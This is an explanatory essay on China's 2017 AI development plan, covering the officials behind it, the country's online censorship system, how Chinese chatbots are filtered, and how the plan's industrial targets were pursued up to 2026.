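# China's 2017 AI Development Plan: Industrial Ambition and Content Control

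## Who makes AI policy in China, and how online speech is controlled

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government also requires companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to keep the answers within political limits. In *The Locknet*, a study of Chinese internet control published by ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson (2025) think Communist Party leaders regard both censorship and growth as essential to their rule. In their view, observers who long predicted that Beijing would loosen its hold on the internet to keep the economy growing misread the Party. Combining censorship with growth is harder for language models than for social media, because a company that censors a model may have to alter the product itself,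 while a social network only has to delete posts.

### The plan and the people behind it

A plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, sets out priorities and is not a law. Laws come from the legislature, the National People's Congress, and a company that ignores the 2017 plan breaks no law. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry in a database of Chinese law, lists the plan as "Government policy". The cover notice of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is addressed to every provincial government, every ministry and every institution directly under the State Council, with the instruction "please carefully implement".

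Those officials had considerable freedom in how to do so. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) contrasts the plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built. For AI, the central government drew up what the article calls a "wish list" of hundreds of technologies, including smart fisheries and brain-inspired chips. Mayors, governors and university presidents then picked the items that suited them and used subsidies, public contracts and friendly regulation to get private companies to deliver them. Police in Beijing's Changping district, for instance, spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software that tracks people through security cameras. Central officials kept tighter control over chips and military projects.

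MacroPolo attributes mayors' support for AI to their hopes of promotion. The Party evaluates local officials, and the State Council's endorsement of AI gave them a new way to stand out. The evaluation criteria are secret, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits well with the rush of provincial AI strategies after 2017.

The Party leadership sits above the State Council and wants technology that adds to national power and wealth without weakening the Party's control over information. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, that the Party holds real political power even inside state bodies, through reporting lines or internal Party committees. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set the direction for AI regulation, for example by calling in 2018 for AI that is "reliable, and controllable", and left ministries and scholars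 to work out the details. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan (2023) found no sign that Xi had micromanaged these rules as he had the "zero COVID" lockdowns.

The State Council mainly wants AI to drive economic growth and industrial upgrading, and it issues the major development plans. Below it, three bodies matter most for AI, and their priorities differ.

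The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) wants strong research. The State Council placed the office responsible for carrying out the plan inside MOST (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017, closing section). The ministry was probably also the plan's lead author. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology, and it now puts more effort into advising the leadership and less into domestic AI rules.

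The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) exists to keep online content within the Party's limits. It had only a marginal part in AI policy in 2017 but later became the main author and enforcer of China's binding rules on algorithms and AI. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, wants growth, so it has reason to resist rules that would hold back an industry. Sheehan reports that the leadership made it the coordinator of AI policy across ministries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No one announced this role, and Sheehan cannot say how it works or how well, but some public evidence is consistent with it. The NDRC was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and analysts at the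 Carnegie Endowment treat the order of signatures as one measure of influence in the Chinese system. In July 2026 the NDRC also led the release of an action plan on international AI cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

These bodies compete for influence, budgets and the leadership's attention, so Chinese AI policy is better understood as the result of bargaining within political limits than as a single planner's design.

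### Keeping foreign sites out

China built its system of speech control long before chatbots arrived. The best-known part is the Great Firewall, a set of hundreds or perhaps thousands of devices that inspect internet traffic at the border and disrupt connections carrying forbidden material. Computer scientists have repeatedly found that between 3 and 25 percent of "sensitive" traffic gets through even when no one tries to evade the firewall. Batke and Edelson argue that this is good enough for the authorities, since a slow connection or a missing app discourages most people from trying to get through.

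The authorities also keep many foreign apps out of Chinese app stores. GreatFire.org, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, found that 66 of the 108 most downloaded apps worldwide were unavailable to iPhone users in China. The authorities sometimes weigh the economic cost of blocking a service. In 2013 they blocked GitHub, where programmers share code, but quickly backed down after a public outcry. Access has been intermittent since.

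Without the foreign services, people talk on Chinese ones, such as the messaging app WeChat and the microblog Weibo. Messages between two users in China never cross the border, where the Firewall operates, so inspecting them requires another mechanism.

### Delegated censorship

Within China, the state sets limits on online speech, and private companies must enforce them or face punishment. Under this system of delegated censorship, companies use both filters and human reviewers.

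The rules are broad. A Cybersecurity Law that took effect in June 2017 increased companies' censorship duties (Freedom House, *Freedom on the Net 2018*). Over two weeks in August and September 2017, shortly after the State Council published the AI plan, the CAC issued further regulations that pressed platforms to police their users and forums to refuse service to anyone who would not register under a real name (The Strategist, *Internet censorship*). Officials sometimes issue specific orders too, as in August 2023, when they told platforms to remove the songs, videos, encyclopedia entries and merchandise of a band called Slap.

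Mostly, however, companies have to guess what to censor. Studies show that lists of banned words differ from company to company and change over time, which suggests that no official master list exists. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, offer a plausible reason: companies could use an official list as an excuse whenever something missing from it caused trouble. Without one, a company that is unsure what is banned has reason to delete more than it must.

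Software first compares each post with the company's keyword list, then either removes a match or passes it to a person. Some terms are sensitive only in combination. A censor at a major search engine explained that "concentration camp" is not sensitive alone but becomes so next to "Xinjiang", the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Users once evaded this filter by writing words that sound like the banned ones, but by 2021 the search company Baidu and WeChat's owner, Tencent, had begun checking for these too.

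To study Chinese censorship from inside, King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on numerous Chinese sites, submitted randomly assigned texts and checked from computers around the world which ones the censors removed (*Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, 2014). They also set up their own social media site with software from Chinese firms. When they asked the firms' customer support how to stay out of trouble with the government, the staff told them, according to The World's *Harvard researchers went undercover to reveal Chinese censorship tactics on the Internet* (2014).

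Human reviewers take what the software cannot settle. The search engine's censor said that front-line staff check more than 10,000 items a day, which over an eight-hour shift leaves under three seconds for each. Another worker, in Global Voices' *Confessions from a Chinese censorship worker* (2023), described two tasks, reviewing posts in bulk and compiling reports on public opinion for the platform's operators. The work takes a lot of people. At ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and its foreign sibling TikTok, more than a fifth of over 100,000 employees were content moderators by figures that ChinaFile published. Machine learning has taken over more of the scanning since, but Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, finds that people still make the final call on ambiguous posts. (Nathan Law is an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist and hopes that the system has weak points.)

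Companies stay attentive because the CAC can fine them or shut them down. The South China Morning Post reported that the online company NetEase had to pay a fine and suspend comments in its news app because of what users had written there. According to Freedom House, the authorities had closed or revoked the licences of more than 3,000 websites. The CAC also runs its own checks. In 2020 it hired a state research institute to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and test their responses in real time.

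Officials have reason to check whether platforms follow censorship directives. Lively discussion keeps users on a platform, and the social scientist Blake Miller, who studied censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo, found that platforms sometimes disobey directives when obeying would reduce engagement. Censorship in practice is therefore a compromise between what officials want and what companies can tolerate.

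Much of the censorship of online speech happens before anyone posts, because users censor themselves. In a 2015 survey of more than 2,000 Chinese internet users, nearly 25 percent said they had several times changed what they meant to write to avoid censorship, and almost 7 percent said they had done so many times. These figures are probably low, since people wary of censors may also be wary of survey-takers. In 2024, researchers interviewed 22 users, all of whom said they censored themselves. The interviewees felt sure they knew where the boundary of acceptable speech lay, but none could define it clearly, and they disagreed about it.

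### Censorship and moderation

Much of what Chinese platforms remove is fraud, pornography or impersonation that platforms elsewhere would also remove. Batke and Edelson call a removal censorship only if the government demanded it, formally or informally, and the company faced a real threat of consequences for refusing. They call it moderation if it follows from the company's own rules, such as a ban on advertising a rival's service. Users who dislike a platform's rules can switch to another platform, but avoiding the state's rules might require leaving the country.

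This definition is clear, but it counts the removal of a wide range of material as censorship. A state order to delete pornography meets both conditions, and so does an order to delete any mention of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Censorship is political when the state orders the removal of facts or opinions because they bear on its own rule.

Chinese regulation combines political censorship with ordinary content moderation. The criminologist Lennon Chang, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2018), described a cybersecurity law that covers terrorism, obscenity, hate crime and fake news alongside the separation of Taiwan and Tibet and "anti-socialism". *The Locknet*, a slide presentation of a study by Edelson and Batke, adds sensational headlines, celebrity gossip and improper comments on tragedies to the list of what platforms must remove. The same filters and reviewers handle all of it, so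 the number of moderators at ByteDance is a poor measure of how much political censorship the company carries out.

The difference shows in how companies explain their rules. WeChat publishes detailed examples of forbidden gambling content but none of content that "subverts state power", because an example would spread what the company has to suppress.

### How a language model is built and offered

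Chatbots are a new source of speech for this system to control. They run on large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers tune the weights on enormous amounts of text until the program is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. The model picks up grammar, facts and opinions from that text, but learns little about what the text leaves out. Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that after decades of censorship, some kinds of information, such as accounts of protests, are largely absent from the Chinese text used to train models. Developers can also filter the text before training.

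After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of desired answers, often with people or other programs rating its attempts. This teaches the model to follow instructions, adopt a certain tone and decline some requests. American developers use this training to stop models from helping with weapons, and Chinese developers use it for similar purposes and to instil the "core socialist values" that the Party promotes.

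A company can also add a separate filter to the application, the website or app through which people reach the model. This is the same kind of keyword filter that social media platforms use. It checks the user's question and the model's answer as they appear and cuts the conversation off when it finds a banned term. Users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot have seen it write an answer, delete it seconds later and replace it with "Let's talk about something else."

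Finally, the developer decides who gets the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users see only the application. With open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen series, anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own machines. The download does not include the company's live filter, which is why a Chinese model, as Batke and Edelson report, gives more censored answers on a server in China than on a foreign one. Anything the developer trained into the model stays in the downloaded weights.

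## What the 2017 plan says

The State Council issued its AI plan in July 2017, before chatbots built on large language models existed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders then understood AI as a set of specific uses, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation. The plan therefore mostly covers industries, laboratories and public services.

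The push for a national plan came partly from scientists. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment" that made officials rethink their AI strategy, according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). In July 2016 the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other academicians proposed a national AI programme, and the leadership soon ordered a plan, according to Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, at a briefing held the day after the plan was published (State Council Information Office, 2017). Li said that his ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had led the drafting, with help from several hundred experts, and that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, had approved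 the text.

### Why the State Council wanted AI

The plan begins with competition between states. It calls AI a "strategic technology" and says developed countries are already trying to secure talent, standards and core technology. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether China meant to challenge American dominance, and Li answered that the plan was not aimed at any country. Ding nevertheless found evidence that Chinese planners used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point.

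The economic argument starts from the slower growth that Chinese officials call the "new normal". AI is supposed to drive new growth by changing how factories, farms, banks and warehouses work. Ding considers this the main immediate reason for the effort.

The third reason is what Chinese officials call social governance, which covers both public services and public order. China's population is ageing and its environment is under strain, so the plan calls for AI in hospitals, schools, courts and elderly care. In the same paragraph, it says that AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and will play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability.

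The plan's fourth area is national security. It calls for civilian and military researchers to share AI technology with each other, and for the armed forces to use it in command decisions, war games and equipment.

The plan claims that China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents and held a leading position in speech and visual recognition, and it counts the country's data and large domestic demand as advantages. But it also acknowledges that China had few major original results in basic theory or core algorithms and was well behind in high-end chips, key equipment and software. The supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand". Li told reporters that high-end talent was what Chinese companies lacked most compared with foreign ones. To address these gaps, the plan calls for recruiting scientists from abroad, opening AI institutes in universities, admitting more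 graduate students and funding research on a long list of topics, including brain-inspired and quantum computing.

### Three steps to 2030

The State Council set goals for three dates. The table follows DigiChina's translation, and all the output figures are minimums.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Overall level in step with the world's most advanced | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Theory, technology and applications lead the world; China is the primary AI innovation centre |
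| Core AI industry | 150 billion yuan | 400 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | 1 trillion yuan | 5 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |
| Law and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | First AI laws, ethical norms and policy system; ability to assess and control AI security | More complete laws, ethical norms and policy system |

By Ding's conversion, the 2030 figures come to about $151 billion for the core industry and $1.5 trillion for the related ones.

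To meet these targets, the core industry has to grow by a factor of 400/150, or about 2.67, from 2020 to 2025, which is roughly 22 percent a year. From 2025 to 2030 it has to grow by a factor of 2.5, or about 20 percent a year. China's whole economy was growing at about 6.5 percent a year when the State Council set these targets.

The plan's targets called for the fastest growth in the first three years. Ding compared the 2020 target with a market research firm's estimate for 2017 and found that the industry would have to grow tenfold, more than doubling every year. He cautions that the State Council may have started from a different estimate of the industry's size.

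The targets for related industries, by contrast, imply growth of about 38 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 15 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. AI was apparently expected to spread quickly through the rest of the economy in the first period and more slowly in the second.

These targets are imprecise because the plan does not define the core industry. Ding calls the line between core and related industries "fuzzy". He notes that in some other government documents, the core consists of AI technologies that any industry could use, while smart cars, wearable devices and robots count as related. The Chinese text also describes AI as "driving" (带动) the related industries to their targets, without explaining how much of a carmaker's or hospital supplier's sales to credit to AI. Whether China has met the targets therefore depends on what the statisticians counted.

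The plan's legal goals are much vaguer than its economic ones, and their schedule is slower. By 2020 China was to have only "initial" rules, and only in some areas. Still, the drafters took rule-making seriously as a goal. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) lists the shaping of ethical norms as one of the plan's three main aims, alongside world leadership and a trillion-yuan industry.

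### The principles and the people in charge

The plan sets out four guiding principles. "Technology-led" means funding frontier research over the long term in the hope of original breakthroughs, so that China can move first instead of catching up. "Systems layout" means the state coordinates research projects, laboratories and talent training, using the socialist system's capacity to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

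Under the "market-dominant" principle, companies have the main say over which technical approaches to pursue and which product standards to adopt. The government remains responsible for planning, policy support, security, market supervision and ethical rules. Li said the government would take on the core, major and forward-looking projects and leave the rest to companies.

The "open-source and open" principle commits China to sharing tools and taking part in international research. It was written with shared computing frameworks, data sets and cloud services in mind, rather than the open-weight models for which Chinese companies have since become known. It also covers military-civilian sharing, including passing civilian inventions to the military.

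The second and third principles are in tension, because a state that concentrates its forces has to choose projects, while a market leaves that choice to companies. In practice officials combined them by assigning fields to private firms that were already strong. When MOST launched the plan's implementation on 15 November 2017, it named four companies to build national platforms, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. Baidu got self-driving vehicles, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, intelligent voice.

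The plan has no overall budget. It proposes tax breaks, government investment funds and venture capital, as well as a research programme called "1 + N". The "1" is a new national project for AI theory and shared technology, and the "N" stands for existing state programmes that would support it, in fields such as chips, brain science and robotics.

The State Council put a leading small group for science and technology reform in charge of overall coordination. The group is one of several high-level bodies through which Xi Jinping exercises influence. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, report that 15 other agencies joined the implementation office inside MOST and that three of its seats went to military organisations. They regard the NDRC as equally influential because it had broad discretion over spending and could quickly give grants to AI companies.

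MOST also set up an advisory committee. Its 27 members were mostly academics, with five from industry, according to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The chairman, Pan Yunhe, specialized in advanced manufacturing. Triolo and Goodrich's list of members includes experts on chips, immunology, farming and military information systems, but no one from the CAC.

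### AI as an instrument of control

The plan contains a good deal about control, nearly all of it about using AI to watch and manage people. The public safety section calls for systems that monitor threats, give early warning of them and control them. It also calls for police products that analyse video and recognise people by their bodies or faces, and encourages communities and cities to set up demonstration zones. Elsewhere the plan proposes an AI-supported "social credit system" to make dealings between people cheaper and less risky.

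Li used surveillance cameras as an example at the briefing. He said officials already looked at footage after something had gone wrong, but an intelligent system could use large amounts of data to warn them beforehand. Triolo and Goodrich report that two months later Meng Jianzhu, the official then in charge of law enforcement, spoke of using AI to improve the state's powers of prediction and warning in "social stability management". Ding also considers social stability one of the plan's real aims and points to local governments that had begun using AI in policing and the courts.

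The plan also calls for AI itself to be "secure and controllable". The surrounding text concerns risks other than chatbot censorship, which the phrase may bring to mind today. The plan directs officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and calls for penalties for those who misuse data, violate privacy or act "contrary to moral ethics". At the briefing Li discussed jobs, law and social ethics, and at the November launch MOST's leaders mentioned employment, ethics and privacy.

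The same part of the plan calls for a system of security evaluation. Regulators are to supervise AI from the design of an algorithm to the use of the product, and to build platforms for testing and certifying AI systems. They are also to study AI's effects on national security and state secrets. This language is broad enough to cover a political check on a chatbot's answers, and "moral ethics" could be read that way too. But the plan names no such check, and the product qualities it lists for evaluation include complexity, risk, interpretability and economic impact.

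The plan explicitly addresses speech only in a short passage on "public opinion guidance", the Party's term for steering what people think. Officials are to use traditional and new media to publicise progress in AI and make its healthy development "a consensus in all of society", and to guide opinion promptly when AI raises social, ethical or legal problems. The passage does not address what an AI system might say to people.

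The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), does not refer to censorship, "core socialist values" or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The word 内容 ("content"), a central term in Chinese internet regulation, appears only in connection with virtual-reality footage and university courses.

The 2017 plan covers machines that produce language. It calls for "free interaction" between people and computers and for software that understands and generates text in many styles, languages and subjects. It also calls for companion apps that give emotional support to the elderly, and assistants that understand a user's feelings. Strikingly, it sets no political limits on what such apps may tell people.

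Li's forecast may help explain why. He told reporters that experts abroad generally did not expect AI close to human intelligence until around 2050. Speech systems in 2017 mostly transcribed, translated or answered narrow questions, so officials had little reason to imagine a program that would discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre with millions of users.

The division of labour among ministries probably mattered as well. A separate leading group for cybersecurity sat above the CAC and sometimes competed with the science group, which the State Council had assigned to promote AI laws. The CAC had some earlier involvement in AI, since Ding lists it among the four agencies that issued an AI industry plan in 2016. But even in February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich expected it to deal mainly with law, standards, cybersecurity and data privacy, and did not mention the content that AI systems produce.

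The plan's silence is therefore weak evidence that the Party intended to leave AI content uncontrolled. The CAC was already tightening its rules for online platforms that summer, and the drafters had no need to repeat them. The later rules on AI content grew out of that work. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces them to the Party's worries between 2017 and 2020 about face-swap videos and about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose what each reader saw.

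### What the translators made of it

Four people who had translated the plan published an accompanying analysis for DigiChina within two weeks of its release. In that analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre warned against reading the plan as a bid for world domination. He thought its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, city traffic and the conduct of civil servants.

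Creemers's main criticism was that the plan was "not a moonshot". The American moon programme had one clear goal, while this document resembled "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives" and offered little idea of how to reach them beyond spending money. He also thought some passages were included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. The output targets, however, have dates and numbers that officials can check, and he expected the government to put considerable resources behind the plan.

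Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, took the ambition more seriously. She saw a detailed research agenda with sustained funding and thought China might surpass the United States. She was also the most direct of the four about political control, writing that Chinese authorities were already using facial recognition to find criminals and dissidents and that the Party would steer AI to suit its interests.

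Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as an attempt by MOST, which had been losing influence, to stay relevant by tying AI to almost every science programme it ran. Li's account of the drafting also gives the NDRC and the engineering academy a part, so the ministry's interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Triolo and Webster praised the call for laws and ethical principles as "uncommonly foresighted", but expected China's rules to reflect its own system of government. They also noted that success in one language need not carry over to another, so a Chinese company could build the world's best software for understanding Chinese and still have nothing to sell abroad.

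They doubted that government scientists and planners would lead Chinese AI. They thought private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers, and that these companies' momentum alone would probably put China among the leaders in several applications by 2030. In early 2018 Triolo and Goodrich still described the government as benefiting from a boom that private companies had started. They noted that similar national campaigns for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to have faded.

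## How the plan's industrial targets were pursued, and where they stand

Unlike those earlier campaigns, the AI plan did not fade. Ministries turned it into product targets, provinces wrote their own versions, and state investment funds financed it. In 2025, by the government's count, the core AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan, the plan's goal for 2030. That count is a poor guide to whether China leads in AI, because officials had not agreed by mid-2026 on what belongs in the core industry, and revenue does not measure the quality of technology.

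### From the plan to projects

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The ministry chose eight kinds of product, from networked cars to smart home devices, and set numerical targets for most of them to reach by 2020. Face recognition systems had to detect more than 97 percent of faces in busy scenes and identify more than 90 percent correctly. Speech software had to recognise Chinese with 96 percent accuracy. Translation between Chinese and English had to be more than 85 percent accurate, a target that meant little without a named test because translation quality has no agreed percentage scale.

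The chip target was more precise. The ministry wanted a data-centre chip that could perform 128 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, at more than 1 trillion per watt. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, rated its best chip of 2017 at about 120 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 910, released in 2019, reached 256 trillion, twice the target speed, but it drew up to 310 watts and so missed the efficiency target. Huawei relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the chip, and new American rules forced TSMC to stop in 2020.

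To find companies for this work, the ministry published another document in 2018, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*. It covers 16 areas, sets goals for each and includes application forms for companies seeking government support.

Basic research went through a separate national AI project that the 2017 plan had proposed. A 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, asked for a brain-inspired neural network with at least a million neurons that worked far better in noisy conditions and needed much less labelled data. The winners had to publish their data, models and code. The call's five broad research directions all came from the 2017 plan, and none was explicitly language modelling. OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in the same year.

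### Provinces and cities

Local governments moved quickly. In May 2018 Jiangsu's economy and information commission sent every city in the province a plan for carrying out both the State Council's document and the ministry's. The plan listed Jiangsu's strengths as speech and image recognition, robots, drones, sensors and chips, which is close to the ministry's list of priorities. The commission wanted a first-mover advantage. Other provinces were working from the same two documents.

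Shanghai's plan of December 2021 aimed for a local AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025, according to Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper. The State Council had set the same figure for the whole country's core AI industry.

Most of the industry nevertheless settled where technology companies already were. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong, five of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions, accounted for more than 80 percent of it in 2025. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites this figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT.

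### The state as venture capitalist

Much of the public money for AI companies comes through government venture capital funds. A government agency runs each fund and can veto its investments. The capital comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. Officials want a financial return, but they also use the funds to build up favoured industries, and many funds have to invest locally.

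*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces where this money went. The researchers matched two commercial databases of investment deals with the registration records of 80 million Chinese firms. Because government funds made 82 percent of their investments through other funds, the researchers followed each chain of ownership, through up to four layers, until they reached a company that made a product or sold a service. They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

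The study defines AI firms broadly, as any company whose registered business description contains a term such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and 1.4 million companies qualify. Some of the $184 billion therefore probably went to businesses that few people would call AI companies.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread across the country roughly in line with AI firms. Government funds also backed weaker firms. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much AI software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, government-backed firms had since increased their software output by about 500 percent, growing faster than privately backed firms. This has been interpreted as evidence against the view that officials simply waste the money.

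Growth rates, however, favor firms that start small. A firm that goes from two products to twelve grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from six to thirty grows by only 400 percent but makes far more software. Privately backed firms in the study likewise still had the larger total output at the end. The number of software products also does not measure their quality.

Both the government and private investors funded 4,115 AI firms, and in about 71 percent of the cases examined the government invested first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in a firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, and the difference was largest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors treat an official's choice as a signal, perhaps about which firms fit future policy.

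The signal may also be about connections. The study acknowledges that investors may value a firm's ties to government, or the openings for corruption that come with them. Government funds did not choose firms at random, so the study cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of picking firms that were about to grow anyway or that went on to win government contracts. It calls for more evidence on whether the funds' results justify the cost.

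In 2025 the central government added a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 5,000 AI companies* (2025). That is less than a twentieth of what government funds had already invested in AI firms.

### Tax relief, talent and computing power

Tax relief reaches many more companies than the funds do. Certified high-tech companies pay corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of the standard 25. Since 2023, companies in most industries have also been able to deduct 200 yuan from their taxable income for every 100 yuan they spend on research. For a certified company, the extra 100 yuan of deduction saves 15 yuan in tax. Start-ups gain nothing from these tax breaks until they make a profit, and most developers of large models lose money in their early years.

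The plan's main concern was a shortage of skilled people. In 2019 the Ministry of Education allowed a first group of 35 universities to offer an undergraduate degree in AI, and several hundred more have followed.

To expand computing power, the government launched the "East Data, West Computing" programme in 2022, which encourages companies to serve the coast by building data centres in inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. National capacity for AI computing reached 1,590 exaFLOPS in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). One exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second.

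The National Data Administration has also guided 106 industry consortia in building training data sets and set up a network of 39 cities for data annotation, which is labelling text and images so that a model can learn from them. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported these figures on 2 December.

### "AI+" and the new Five-Year Plan

The 2017 plan called for building an AI industry and spreading its products at the same time. Since 2024 the emphasis has shifted towards spreading the products. Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI+" initiative in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. In August 2025 the State Council set targets under the initiative for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

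Eight agencies drew up MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The CAC, China's content regulator, is listed second, ahead of the NDRC, so it now helps to write industrial policy.

The industry minister said in March 2026 that more than 30 percent of the larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That figure does not distinguish a factory with one inspection camera from one that runs on AI throughout. The gains in CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), an annual report on the industry, are real but modest. A steel mill improved its predictions of how far a sheet would spread, to 83 percent accuracy. An appliance maker used AI to choose the settings for 85 moulding machines and raised its equipment efficiency by 30 percent. CAICT works for the ministry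 that runs the programme, so these are presumably among the better cases.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, gives AI a larger place in China's general economic planning. The Party's Central Committee set out the plan's priorities in October 2025, calling for AI+ across the whole economy and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields where China depends on foreign suppliers. Chips, which were one of several weaknesses the State Council listed in 2017, had by then become one of the industry's main constraints.

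### Idle buildings, cautious investors and scarce chips

Mayors get credit for opening projects whose debts their successors may inherit, a problem that affected chip-making early on. In 2020 the NDRC complained that companies with no experience, technology or skilled staff were rushing into the business. The best-known failure was Hongxin, a Wuhan company that had planned to invest about 128 billion yuan in a chip factory. It ran out of money and owed its contractors, and the local government took it over in November 2020.

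Something similar happened with data centres after ChatGPT appeared. Local governments and companies announced hundreds of them in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that as much as 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Many of the builders had no experience in AI, and the centres they designed for training did not suit companies that wanted to run finished models. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked publicly whether every province really had to go into AI, computing power and electric cars.

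Central officials have tried to discourage this. In guidance issued in January 2025, the State Council barred local governments from creating investment funds to lure companies and told officials not to judge a fund by the losses of a single project. Investors are cautious with public money because the official who approved a failed investment may have to answer for it. State funds have also often made founders promise to buy back the fund's shares if the company misses its goals.

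This matters more as private money has become harder to find. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024, using figures from the data company IT Juzi, that the number of new start-ups in China had fallen from about 51,000 in 2018 to about 1,200 in 2023. The real decline was probably smaller, since such databases add young companies late, but founders and investors described the same trend. The slowing economy, political campaigns against internet companies and tension with Washington all contributed. Government funds did not fill the gap. Officials created an average of 238 local funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but only 115 government funds a year after that, as growth slowed and regulation became stricter.

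American export controls are a limit that Chinese officials cannot remove by spending more. In October 2022 the US government stopped the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many of the tools for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and Washington banned those a year later. Washington blocked another weakened chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200.

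CAICT's report describes a data centre that the American company xAI was building, whose first phase would hold 550,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second, so the first phase would have a capacity of roughly 1,375 exaFLOPS. That is 86 percent of China's entire official AI computing capacity in 2025, though the official total may use a somewhat different measure.

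Chinese chips are improving. CAICT tested some of them with DeepSeek's R1 model and found their answers about as accurate as those from Nvidia's H800. This is encouraging for Chinese companies that want to run models on local chips, but accuracy was the easier part, since the same weights should give much the same answers on any hardware. Speed, cost, the number of chips factories can produce, and the ability to train new models matter more.

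### Did China meet the targets?

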